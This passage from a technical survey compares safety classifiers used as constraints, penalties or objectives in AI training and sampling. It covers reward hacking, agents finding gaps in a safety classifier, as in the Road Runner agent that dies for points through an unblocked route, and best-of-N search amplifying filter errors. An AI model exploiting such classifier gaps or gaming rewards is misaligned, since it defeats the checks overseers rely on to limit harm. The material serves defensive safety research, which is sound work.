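The rule would also stop the walker at a wall running due north, where following the compass would have led in exactly the right direction. It stops there because the correct direction could be any within 60 degrees of the compass, and going north would be a mistake for some of those directions. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule may not prevent the decline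 at all.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. The first claim is too strong when developers have a trusted measure of quality, because they can fit a curve like Gao and colleagues' and predict where quality peaks. Without such a measure or a reliable bound on the proxy's error, they cannot tell how close the peak is.

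### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the trained policy near its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

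Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose the starting policy produces an answer whose score is too high by more than t with probability 1/t³. A new policy gives answers with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.15, less than the 0.19 from sampling two answers and keeping the higher-scoring one. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million one time in 100,000, the average score rises by at least as much and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. A policy can therefore reach any average score with almost no divergence,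 even though its answers are on average no better than before.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the result is reversed, and weakening the penalty improves true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high score, but the language model was extremely unlikely to produce the text they found. Producing that text 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a divergence of about 13. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw probably has a different cause. Kwa and colleagues think errors and quality are not independent, in which case answers that fool a reward model may tend to be bad ones.

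A bounded reward also prevents this failure. A harm classifier's probability lies between 0 and 1, so no single error can be enormous. Developers would lose this protection if they trained on the log-odds, which have no bound.

Kwa and colleagues also considered a system that picks at random among outputs whose proxy score is above a threshold. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, average quality again returns to where it started as the threshold rises. A high threshold can therefore select for a proxy's errors as strongly as maximization does. A harm limit that nearly all ordinary answers meet selects only weakly, but a limit that only one answer in a million meets would select strongly for answers that the classifier has misjudged.

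Laidlaw and colleagues use a different measure of distance. They consider a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy usually encounters. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys as long as cars drive as people do. But a policy trained to maximize average speed had its cars block the highway on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved faster while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

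If the correlation under the reference policy is r, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. The last term, the chi-squared divergence (χ²), is the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the new policy's actions, minus 1. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true improvement as long as χ² is below about 2.8. If an action becomes 100 times as frequent, each occurrence contributes 99 to the chi-squared divergence but only 4.6 to the KL divergence, so the chi-squared divergence increases much more when the new policy makes rare behavior common.

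The bound compares how often each policy reaches each state as well as which actions it takes there. Comparing states matters when small changes add up. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy can give slightly less insulin each time, stay close to the reference policy in every decision, and still leave the patient with dangerous glucose levels. The reference policy earned a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Training on the proxy alone gave −599, and adding a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4. A chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. These figures use the best strength of each penalty, which the researchers could find because the simulation supplies the true reward.

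In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train policies to do well under the worst-case true reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their policies did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' on worst-case reward. Both methods depend on the assumed correlation, and neither method's guarantee covers behavior that the reference policy never shows. Both also limit new behavior whether or not it is harmful. A harm classifier used as a constraint can allow harmless new behavior, if it classifies that behavior correctly.

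### From a cost limit to a price on harm

In a constrained Markov decision process with a single harm classifier, let R be a policy's expected total reward, C its expected total harm score, and d the limit. The problem is to

maximize R, subject to C ≤ d

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use a standard method that combines reward and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

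L = R − λ(C − d), with λ ≥ 0

We can understand why this works by imagining an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses the multiplier λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, C − d is positive, and the opponent can make L as negative as they like by raising λ. If the policy is below the limit, any positive λ would increase L, so the opponent chooses zero and L equals R. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward within the limit.

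Training approximates the contest by alternating two steps. The first improves the policy on R − λC with λ fixed. The second adds a small multiple of C − d to λ, keeping λ at or above zero. Safe RLHF, a method for fine-tuning language models under a limit on a learned cost, trains this way.

Because of the second step, the multiplier λ falls to zero when a policy's average score stays below the limit. Suppose λ is 15, the limit is 0.1, the average score is 0.04 and the step size is 10. Each update changes λ by 10 × (0.04 − 0.1) = −0.6. If the average score stays the same, λ reaches zero after 25 updates. The policy then trains as if there were no classifier, until its average score exceeds the limit and λ rises again.

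At the optimum, either the multiplier λ is zero or the average harm score is exactly at the limit. When λ is positive, it equals the extra reward the policy could earn per unit of additional harm score if the limit were loosened slightly. λ also determines how hard training pushes the harm score down, so the push is stronger when the forbidden behavior would earn more reward.

Moskovitz and colleagues apply the same idea to reward models. They set a threshold at the score beyond which text gets worse as the score rises. In one version, training requires each score to reach its threshold, and its multiplier falls to zero once it does. The score may still rise as a side effect of the rest of the training, but training no longer rewards the policy for raising it. Finding the threshold requires an independent measure of quality, as does finding the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve.

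### An example with three actions

Suppose an agent can choose among three actions:

- A has reward 5 and harm score 0.
- B has reward 8 and harm score 0.2.
- C has reward 12 and harm score 0.6.

The average harm score may not exceed 0.1, and for now the scores are correct.

The agent can meet the limit by always choosing A, for a reward of 5. It does better by choosing A and B half the time each, which gives an average harm score of 0.1 and an average reward of 6.5. Choosing C one time in six and A otherwise gives only about 6.2, because B adds more reward per unit of harm than C does. B adds 3 points for 0.2 of harm, or 15 per unit, while C adds 7 points for 0.6, or about 11.7 per unit.

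The multiplier at the optimum is 15. If the limit rose from 0.1 to 0.11, the agent could choose B 55% of the time and earn 6.65, which is 0.15 more reward for 0.01 more harm.

A fixed penalty gives a different result. The table shows each action's reward minus a penalty proportional to its harm score.

| Penalty per unit of harm score | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | C |
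| 12 | 5 | 5.6 | 4.8 | B |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 3 | A or B |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 0 | A |

With a fixed multiplier below 10, the agent always chooses C. Between 10 and 15 it always chooses B, which is twice as harmful as the limit allows, and above 15 it always chooses A. At exactly 15, A, B and all mixtures of them are tied, so the agent has no reason to prefer the equal mixture. A multiplier that changes during training can solve this by moving around 15 while the agent switches between A and B. The standard guarantee, which Moskovitz and colleagues describe, covers the average over all of training, so the policy at the last step may still be over the limit.

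Now suppose the classifier wrongly gives C a score of 0.05, while its true harm is still 0.6. The agent chooses C every time and earns 12. The average score is 0.05, which is below the limit, so the multiplier falls to zero. Nothing measured during training shows a problem, but the true average harm is six times the limit.

With correct scores, only A passes a gate with a threshold of 0.1. The agent earns 5, which is 1.5 less than under the cost limit, but it never causes B's harm. After the classifier's error, C also passes and a reward-seeking agent chooses it every time, so the gate fails in the same way as the cost limit even though it is stricter.

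The stricter rule also gives the agent more to gain from the classifier's error. The missed violation raises the agent's reward from 6.5 to 12 under the cost limit, a gain of 5.5, and from 5 to 12 under the gate, a gain of 7. So whether a tighter rule makes a system safer depends partly on how many violations the classifier misses and how easily the system can find them.

### Which errors a system gains from

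A system that only minimized the harm score would still choose A, whose score is 0, despite the error in C's score. A fixed penalty of more than 140 per unit would also stop the agent from choosing C, since even a score of 0.05 would then subtract more than the 7 points of extra reward. In this case, using the classifier as an objective is safer than using it as a constraint, although a penalty that large would also rule out much useful behavior with low but nonzero scores.

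Other errors have the opposite effect. Suppose there is a fourth action, D, with reward 1 and a true harm of 0.9, and the classifier wrongly scores it at 0 while giving the harmless action A a score of 0.01. A system that minimizes the harm score now chooses D because its score is lower. An agent penalized more than 400 per unit of harm score also chooses D. With a limit of 0.1 on the harm score, the agent never chooses D, since A earns more and its score is within the limit. An agent behind a gate has no reason to choose D either.

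When the classifier's score is the objective, the agent favors whatever behavior scores lowest, even if that behavior has no other benefit. When the score is a constraint, an error matters when it lets through a behavior with a high reward. If C's reward were 4 instead of 12, the agent would gain nothing from the error in C's score.

A gate and a cost limit also differ in how much they reward low scores. Under a gate, the agent gains nothing by lowering the score of an action that already passes. Under a cost limit, it gains nothing while its average score is well below the limit, but when the average is at the limit, any reduction lets it take high-reward actions more often. In the original example, if the score of B fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the agent could choose B every time and raise its reward from 6.5 to 8. The gain would be the same whether B had become less harmful or the classifier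 had merely started to underestimate its harm. Near its solution, a cost limit that restricts the agent therefore pushes it toward the classifier's errors much as a penalty of the same size would.

How often a system finds errors it can exploit depends on how many options it tries and how common those errors are, and the Lagrangian includes neither. The Lagrangian does show that a constraint can remove the reward for making scores extreme, but that the system still gains whatever reward the forbidden behavior brings when the classifier misses a violation.

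## Searching for the best answer among those a safety filter accepts

Wachi and colleagues studied how the risk from violations that a filter misses grows as a sampler draws more candidate answers. The sampler returns the highest-reward answer that the filter accepts. This procedure, called constrained best-of-N, uses a classifier as a constraint.

### Contamination and amplification

The sampler draws N independent answers to one prompt. The filter gives each a safety score between 0 and 1, where higher means safer, and accepts those that reach a threshold. If the filter accepts none, the sampler returns nothing.

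Safety hacking occurs when the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe. Wachi and colleagues divide it into two stages. The first, contamination, is the presence of unsafe answers among those the filter accepts. The second, amplification, occurs when the reward model scores those unsafe answers higher than the safe ones, so the sampler returns them more often than if it chose at random among the accepted answers.

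Suppose the filter accepts 40 of every 100 answers, and one of the 40 is unsafe. A sampler that picked an accepted answer at random would return an unsafe one 2.5% of the time, however many candidates it drew. Any change from 2.5% as the number of candidates grows comes from how the accepted answers are ranked.

Even without ranking, drawing more answers can do harm if the sampler keeps going until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with programming problems, where a set of tests served as the filter. More tries can't lower the chance that a passing solution is wrong. Problems that take many tries also tend to be harder, and wrong solutions pass more often on hard problems. When wrong solutions were penalized, the best number of tries was often below 10 even with free computation, and it was zero for some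 weak models.

The same applies to harmful answers. Suppose all of a chatbot's answers to a prompt are harmful and the filter misses 1% of them. If the chatbot generates only one answer, a harmful answer gets through 1% of the time, but if it generates up to 100 answers, stopping when the filter accepts one, that rises to 63%.

### How the risk grows with the number of candidates

Pick any reward score t. Let a be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let u be the same probability for an unsafe draw. The sampler is certain to return an unsafe answer if no safe accepted answer scores above t and at least one unsafe accepted answer does. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

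(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − u)^N

The sampler is certain not to return an unsafe answer if the reverse happens, with a safe accepted answer above t and no unsafe one. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at most

1 − (1 − u)^N + (1 − u − a)^N

Both bounds hold for every t, so one can choose whichever t makes each bound tightest.

If 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and score above every possible safe answer, a search that picks the highest-scoring accepted answer can return an unsafe one. With N independent draws, the probability of this is at least 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 0.63 for 100 draws and 0.99 for 500.

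Usually some safe answers score highly too. The probability of safety hacking then depends on the expected numbers of safe and unsafe answers the sampler finds above t, which are Na and Nu respectively. If Na is at most 0.1 and Nu is at least 3, the probability is at least 86%. If Na is at least 3 and Nu is at most 0.1, it is at most 15%.

Wachi and colleagues also prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows if, for some threshold that may rise with N, Na shrinks to zero while Nu grows without limit. This happens when the reward scores of unsafe accepted answers have a heavier upper tail than those of safe ones. Two normal distributions are enough if the reward model's errors have a larger standard deviation on unsafe answers, so the tails don't have to be heavy in the sense that defeats a KL penalty.

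### Why a small average error is not enough

Safety hacking can be almost certain even when a filter's average error, the measure developers usually judge it by, is tiny. Wachi and colleagues show this with a model with only two possible answers. The unsafe answer has probability ε, its safety score exactly meets the threshold b, and its reward score is slightly higher than the safe answer's. The filter and the reward model both score the safe answer correctly.

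The filter's root-mean-square error is then b√ε. With ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.95, this is less than 0.01. If developers checked 5,000 random answers, they would have a 61% chance of seeing no unsafe ones at all. But the sampler returns the unsafe answer whenever it draws it, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^N

The risk is 63% for 10,000 candidates and 99% for about 46,000. If the unsafe answer is ten times rarer, the sampler still reaches the same risk with about ten times as many candidates.

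### A toy problem

Wachi and colleagues simulated the two stages with three classes of answer and a filter threshold of 0.8. The reward model's score is the true reward plus a normally distributed error.

| Class | Share of draws | Truly safe | Safety score | True reward | Standard deviation of reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | Yes | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 1% | No | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
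| C | 60% | No | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The filter correctly rejects C but wrongly accepts B. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 8,192 raised the rate of safety hacking among the answers returned from 0.023 to 0.9996 and lowered the average true reward from 0.786 to 0.200. B is worse than A on average, but its reward scores vary so much that the best of many B answers nearly always outscores the best A answer.

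Other runs confirmed that both stages are necessary. When the sampler chose at random among accepted answers, the rate stayed near its starting value. When the reward errors for B were no larger than those for A, the rate fell to zero by 32 candidates, so a larger search made the system safer. Without B, there was no safety hacking at any number of candidates. When the errors for B were intermediate, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the rate was 0.697 at 8,192 candidates.

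### Tests with language models

The language-model experiment used 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests. For each prompt, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Llama-Guard-3-8B filtered the answers at a safety threshold of 0.95, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed.

Nobody knows the true safety of all these answers, so another learned model served as a proxy. An answer counted as safety hacking if it passed Llama Guard but the classifier from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, labelled it unsafe. The rates exclude cases where the sampler returned nothing.

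With the Beaver reward model, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% for one candidate to 13.4% for 256. When the researchers replaced Beaver with Skywork and kept the same answers, filter decisions and HarmBench labels, the rate fell from 9.1% to 6.8% over the same increase in candidates.

With 256 candidates, the filter accepted only unsafe answers in 1.6% of cases, whichever reward model was used. In another 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, the filter accepted at least one safe answer, but the reward model ranked an unsafe one highest. The filter made the same errors in both setups, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking.

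| Filter and reward model | Safety hacking, 1 candidate | Safety hacking, 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard and Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard and Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma and Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The increase with ShieldGemma, a safety filter from Google, is weaker evidence because the standard errors, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, are large relative to the 2.7-point rise. The breakdown still supports the same conclusion, since unsafe answers that beat safe ones accounted for 13.8 of the 14.8 points with 256 candidates.

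The percentages are less certain than the contrast between Beaver and Skywork. The count of safety hacking excludes harmful answers that both Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier miss, and includes harmless answers that HarmBench wrongly flags. These errors could also distort the contrast if they are more common among answers that one reward model favors. Wachi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as a second judge to rate answers for both safety and usefulness. With Beaver, GPT-5-mini's ratings got worse as N grew, even as Beaver's scores rose.

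The experiment also stops at 256 candidates, so Skywork's result doesn't rule out a later rise. A few unsafe answers with extremely high scores might appear only in a much larger sample.

### When maximizing the safety score would be safer

Wachi and colleagues did not test the filter's score as an objective, but the numbers in their toy problem imply that it would be safe there, even though the constraint fails almost every time. A sampler that returned the answer with the highest safety score would choose A whenever it drew one, because A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.90. The chance of drawing no A is 0.61^10, or about 0.7%, with ten candidates, and practically zero with 8,192.

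The constraint fails because it treats scores of 0.95 and 0.90 the same. Both pass, so the choice between A and B depends only on the reward model. A threshold of 0.92 would also have solved the problem, but developers would need labelled examples of B to know that.

If the two safety scores are swapped, so that B gets 0.95 and A gets 0.90, a sampler that maximizes the safety score now returns an answer from B whenever it draws one, which happens 63% of the time with 100 candidates. The constraint behaves as before because both classes still pass, and its success depends only on the reward model's errors. The table shows the results with many candidates.

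| | Reward errors equal for A and B | Reward errors larger for B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter scores A above B | Both uses are safe | Only the objective is safe |
| Filter scores B above A | Only the constraint is safe | Neither use is safe |

As with the agent choosing among three actions, whether the classifier is safer as a constraint or as an objective depends on where its errors lie. The toy problem is biased toward the objective in one respect, because its safe answers are all equally useful and ranking by safety alone sacrifices no usefulness.

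A sampler that ranks answers by reward minus a weighted, learned harm score falls between these two designs. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a small set of prompts to choose the weight λ so that the average harm score meets a limit. In their tests with two 3-billion-parameter models, smaller weights let the average exceed the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

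Separate learned reward and cost models rated the method as the best compromise among those that don't retrain the language model. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, its ratings hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. Alternatively, lowering the learned cost may have done little to reduce real harm.

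A limit on average cost wouldn't help in the toy problem. If the cost is 1 minus the safety score, a sampler that always returned B would have an average cost of 0.10 and would meet a limit of 0.2.

### Limiting how far selection can go

If the ranking amplifies the filter's errors, one remedy is to give the ranking less influence over which answer is chosen. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied ordinary best-of-N, without a safety filter, and proved that it can get worse once N passes a critical value. They proposed sampling from the candidates with a penalty on chi-squared divergence from the language model's own distribution. On a set of mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while their method's accuracy did not decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses simpler samplers and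 tunes how strongly they favor high-scoring answers.

Wachi and colleagues apply the chi-squared penalty after filtering. Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling, first clips the reward scores to a fixed range. It then gives each accepted answer a weight of

(clipped score − λ) / β, or zero if that is negative

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and λ (a different quantity from the weight on harm) is chosen so that the weights average 1. The sampler draws one answer at random in proportion to the weights. A high reward score makes an answer more likely to be drawn from among many, but never certain.

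In the toy problem, with β = 1 and scores clipped to the range 0 to 4, no weight can exceed 5. An accepted answer is therefore at most five times as likely to be chosen as under random choice. Since 2.5% of accepted answers are unsafe, the rate of safety hacking can't exceed 12.5%, however many candidates the sampler draws. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.02 raised it to 15% at 8,192 candidates.

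A more general theorem covers any method of selecting among accepted answers. Let κ be the unsafe share of accepted answers, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the method's choices and a random choice among them. Then

probability of safety hacking ≤ κ + √(χ² κ(1 − κ))

With κ = 0.025 and χ² = 0.25, the limit is about 10%. N does not appear in the formula, so a larger search does not raise this limit as long as the divergence stays bounded. Wachi and colleagues call this coverage control, because the method must keep covering the range of accepted answers instead of concentrating on a few.

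Coverage control limits amplification but does not reduce contamination. Even with no divergence, the sampler returns unsafe answers at the rate κ, which only a better filter can lower. Limiting the ranking's influence also loses some of its benefit when the reward model scores safe answers higher. With Skywork and 256 candidates, for example, constrained pessimistic sampling had a safety-hacking rate of 8.7%, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-N.

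### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

A different remedy is to make the filter harder to exploit. Several theories of the world may fit the available data, and each gives its own probability that a proposed action will cause harm. If a guardrail averages these probabilities, a correct theory with little weight barely affects the result. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that instead uses whichever theory gives the highest probability of harm among those that are still plausible.

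Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities (their probabilities given the data) of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%. Under these theories, the risk of harm from a certain action is 0.1%, 0.5% and 80%, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.2%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would allow the action. If the third theory still counts as plausible, the cautious estimate is 80% and the guardrail blocks the action.

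To decide which theories are plausible, the method ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δ times the probability that the true theory had before any data came in, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

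true risk of harm ≤ highest risk given by any plausible theory

The bound holds for all actions and all times at once, so it covers whichever action an agent picks when it searches through thousands. A low average error would not rule out a large error on that one action.

The guardrail has to be cautious. If the true theory began with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, α has to be below 0.00005, which lets very improbable theories block an action. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent with ten possible actions and up to 25 steps. The agent earned rewards, but any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. A small α made the guardrail reject almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging the theories.

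Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted a risk of up to 10% per action, because the risk accumulates over a run. If each of 25 actions carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among those the system considers and the posterior probabilities to be exact. For realistic problems, a neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, and the bound would then no longer rule out missed violations. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

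*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a system of this kind, called Scientist AI, to reject another AI system's actions when it estimates that their probability of harm is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a predictor is unlikely to develop harmful goals if its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. To cause serious harm while serving as a guardrail, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries, and nothing in its training would favor that pattern.

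This argument concerns only the predictor's own goals, not unintentional mistakes or adversarial queries. Even if it holds, a trained predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. An agent could find those queries by submitting many proposed actions and carrying out the approved one with the highest expected reward, much as constrained best-of-N finds the filter's errors.

### Search that builds on earlier scores

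Wachi and colleagues' theorems on constrained best-of-N assume that the sampler draws candidates independently, filters them once and then ranks them. The candidates can be single answers or whole plans. The theorems don't cover the many systems that use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next. These systems may revise an answer that scored well, or extend the most promising branches of a tree of partial plans. Wachi and colleagues expect that such adaptive search may amplify a filter's errors more than constrained best-of-N does, because it can steer generation toward those errors, but they have not measured the effect.

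*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyzes a related problem in mathematics, where a learned verifier scores partial solutions and the search extends the one with the highest score. At every step, this favors partial solutions that the verifier overrates. If the search had a 1% chance of choosing an overrated dead end at each step, it would have a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps. Keeping several partial solutions at each step helps, because it takes more errors to displace all the sound ones, but it doesn't remove the problem.

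In that analysis, the verifier's score is the objective. A safety filter that checked every step might catch some unsafe plans that a single check at the end would miss. It would also provide the search with feedback at every step about what the filter accepts.

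## Experiments with game-playing agents and simulated robots

When a classifier checks every move of a game-playing agent, the agent gets feedback millions of times about which moves pass. Games and simulators are good for studying how the agent responds to this feedback, because the program can record every true violation. Researchers can count the classifier's misses directly, whereas the language-model tests of constrained best-of-N needed another learned model as a judge.

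### Blocking and penalizing in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports an early direct comparison of a gate with a penalty. Agents were meant to learn three Atari games without ever committing certain acts, called catastrophes. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it had to get through the first level without losing a life.

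For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to take a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. These decisions became the training data for a classifier, the Blocker, which took over for the next 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed. The researchers set its threshold to avoid missing catastrophic actions, accepting many false alarms as long as the agent could still learn the game.

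The comparison agent started with the same human oversight. After that, it received penalties for catastrophes, but nothing blocked them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than all the reward an agent could earn in an episode, so an agent could never gain more from a catastrophe than it lost. Such a large penalty wasn't possible in Space Invaders, because the learning algorithm there reduced every reward to +1 or −1.

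Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The blocked agent caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The penalized agent did far better than one with no oversight, but it never stopped causing catastrophes in any of the three games.

In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it rarely met the penalty, and further training eroded what it had learned until it had to cause another catastrophe to relearn it. To check this, Saunders and colleagues counted the catastrophes that the blocked agent attempted and found about 1.2 per hundred episodes. Making the agent always choose its most probable action didn't lower the rate. Stopping its training cut the rate to 0.3 per hundred, and doing both cut it to zero. While training continued, the agent's probability of taking a catastrophic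 action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%, even after it had mastered the game.

The Pong agent found no errors in the classifier to exploit, so the result has little to do with Goodhart's law. The Blocker even stopped every catastrophe attempted by an agent that had been rewarded in earlier training for entering the forbidden zone. The penalty failed because it can prevent catastrophes only through what the agent has learned, while a gate blocks actions regardless of what the agent has learned. This advantage matters most during training, since the frozen agent attempted no catastrophes once it no longer acted randomly. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blocking, because the blocked agent also received penalties.

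### The Road Runner failure

Road Runner was a harder test for the classifier because an agent can raise its score by dying. An agent that dies at the right moment on the first level repeats part of it, and it scores more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Earlier researchers had already seen agents learn this trick. The first version of the classifier, called the Blocker, prevented the usual form of the trick, and deaths were rare for a long time.

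After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker failed to block this, presumably because the scene looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight. This was a nearest unblocked strategy, although the agent found it through random exploration, not planning.

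The death rate had jumped several times before then, so the Blocker had other gaps. The agent scored less during those jumps, so it had no incentive to keep dying. Only the gap that raised its score lasted, as the analysis of the Lagrangian method would predict.

The researchers repaired the Blocker by spending 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 training frames and then retraining it. Deaths fell from one every 500 frames to one every 10,000, compared with one every 200 for agents without oversight. The retrained Blocker may still have had a gap that the agent could have exploited for reward but didn't find, since the first Blocker had also looked fairly reliable for 16 million frames.

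A penalty based on the first Blocker's verdicts would probably have failed too, since it would have missed the same deaths. Saunders and colleagues did test a penalized agent in Road Runner, but at random times it got stuck in a policy that made it die quickly, despite the huge penalties.

In a later Atari experiment, *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how long trained agents could play Seaquest, a submarine game, before their first violation. With a gate, a classifier that blocked actions, the median was 4,156 steps, longer than with any other existing method tested, including a cost limit enforced by a Lagrange multiplier. With the paper's own guard, it was 9,634 steps. This guard replaces each forbidden action with the nearest one that satisfies a fixed rule, so it has no learned classifier to fool.

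The gap between 4,156 and 9,634 steps suggests how much less safe a learned classifier can be than an exact rule, though the guard also changed how the agent learned the value of its actions. The classifier gate and the cost limit had similar game scores, with the gate scoring higher in three of five games and the cost limit in two.

### Learning a constraint from an expert

Saunders and colleagues needed a person to identify catastrophes. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning instead infers what is forbidden from the behavior of an expert who avoids it. Suppose the reward favors reaching a goal quickly, and two bridges lead to the goal. If the expert always takes the longer route over the upper bridge, an observer can infer that something is wrong with the lower one, even without knowing that there is a lion on it.

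Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, who give this example, turn the inference into a training procedure. A classifier outputs a number ζ between 0 and 1 for each combination of state and action, where values near 1 mean "permitted". Training alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while its behavior stays almost entirely within what the classifier permits.
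2. Adjust the classifier to increase the average of log ζ over the expert's behavior minus the average of log ζ over the policy's behavior.

The two averages in the second step cancel out where the policy behaves like the expert. If the policy earns reward through behavior the expert never shows, ζ falls for that behavior, and the next policy has to avoid it. An extra term pushes ζ toward 1 everywhere, so that the classifier forbids only as much as is necessary to explain the expert's behavior.

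One test involved reward hacking. An agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a rectangular track, and it earned 3 points each time it drove onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. An agent trained on this reward alone moved on and off a single marked tile and earned more than the expert, who drove around the track. If the marked tiles were six moves apart, for example, driving around would earn half a point per move and moving on and off a tile would earn 1.5. With the learned constraint, the agent stopped doing this and did as well as the expert. A ban on counterclockwise moves would be enough to achieve this, and it is much simpler than a full description of good driving.

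An ordinary classifier, trained to distinguish the expert's behavior from an unconstrained agent's, did much worse as a constraint. One possible reason is that its examples of bad behavior came only from that agent. The alternating procedure keeps adding examples of any new high-reward behavior the policy learns.

Anwar and colleagues also tried using the classifier in the objective by adding log ζ to the reward, which gave an extremely large penalty to any behavior with ζ near zero. On the original tasks, this worked as well as using the classifier as a constraint.

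The classifiers performed differently when the researchers reused them on other robots. The training data came from a simulated four-legged robot with a rule against moving more than 3 units behind its starting point. The researchers then used each classifier as a constraint on a simpler robot with a different task and on a copy of the four-legged robot with two disabled legs. With the classifier from the alternating procedure, both robots performed as well as an expert. The other two classifiers prevented every violation but were so restrictive that the robots earned less reward than unconstrained robots, whose runs ended as soon as they broke the rule. All three classifiers served as constraints in this test, so the difference came from how the researchers had trained them.

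The alternating procedure produces policies that break constraints the classifier hasn't learned yet, which is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous on a real machine. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use only recordings of safe behavior. They reason that if an expert earns the most reward possible within the rules, anything that earns more from the same starting point must break a rule. They therefore train a model of how the robot moves and use it to simulate small variations on the expert's actions. Variations with a higher predicted reward than the expert's become examples of forbidden behavior. If the expert isn't perfect, the method also labels harmless improvements as forbidden.

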